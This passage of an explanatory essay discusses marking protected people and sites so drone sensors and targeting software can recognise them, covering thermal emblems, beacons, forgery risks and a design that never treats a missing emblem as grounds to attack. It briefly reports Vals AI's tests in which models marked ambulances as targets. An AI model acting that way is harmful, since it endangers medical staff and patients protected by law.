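Another approach is to give protected people and places a marking that sensors can read. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are easy to see in daylight but usually don't show up in a heat image. The Protocol's technical annex, as amended in 1993, recommends black primer under the red paint to make the emblem easier to identify with infrared instruments. The primer helps with cameras that use reflected near-infrared light, but much less with those that record body heat.

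A thermal emblem would need different materials, such as metal foil, which emits little heat and reflects the sky. On a clear night, a foil cross on a warm roof would appear dark. Size is a harder constraint. At 25 centimetres per pixel, a 5-metre cross on a hospital roof spans 20 pixels and should be readable, but a medic's armband, about 10 centimetres wide, covers less than half a pixel. Radio or infrared beacons could mark smaller objects, but the drone would need a suitable receiver and software to interpret the signal.

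The existing emblems cover medical and religious staff, hospitals and ambulances. Civil defence workers and cultural sites have separate signs. A readable emblem might have prevented some of the errors in Vals AI's tests, in which models marked ambulances as targets. It would not have helped the passengers in Uruzgan or the student in al-Qaim, because ordinary civilians have no emblem. The Geneva Conventions don't provide one for journalists either, even if their vests are marked.

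Extending the marker to all civilians could make those who don't wear it less safe. Suppose an area has 900 civilians and 100 fighters, and 60% of the civilians and none of the fighters wear the marker. Of the 460 people without it, 360 (78%) are civilians. Software that treated a missing marker as a sign of a fighter would be wrong about most of them and would again reverse the presumption in Article 50.

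Fighters could also copy the marking, since a foil cross is easy to make. Pretending to be a civilian to kill or capture an enemy is perfidy, which the Protocol forbids, and misusing the red cross is unlawful in itself. A beacon could send a coded signal that is harder to forge, but fighters could steal the device. An army that wanted to attack hospitals could also use the signals to find them, so medical staff would need to be able to switch the beacons off.

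In the safest design, the software would block a strike and alert a person if it detected a protective emblem. If it detected none, it would keep the label "unknown", so that a missing emblem never authorised an attack. This would give some protection to fighters hiding under a false emblem, but the law already allows part of that risk. Even a hospital that fighters are using to harm the enemy normally loses its protection only after a warning has been ignored.
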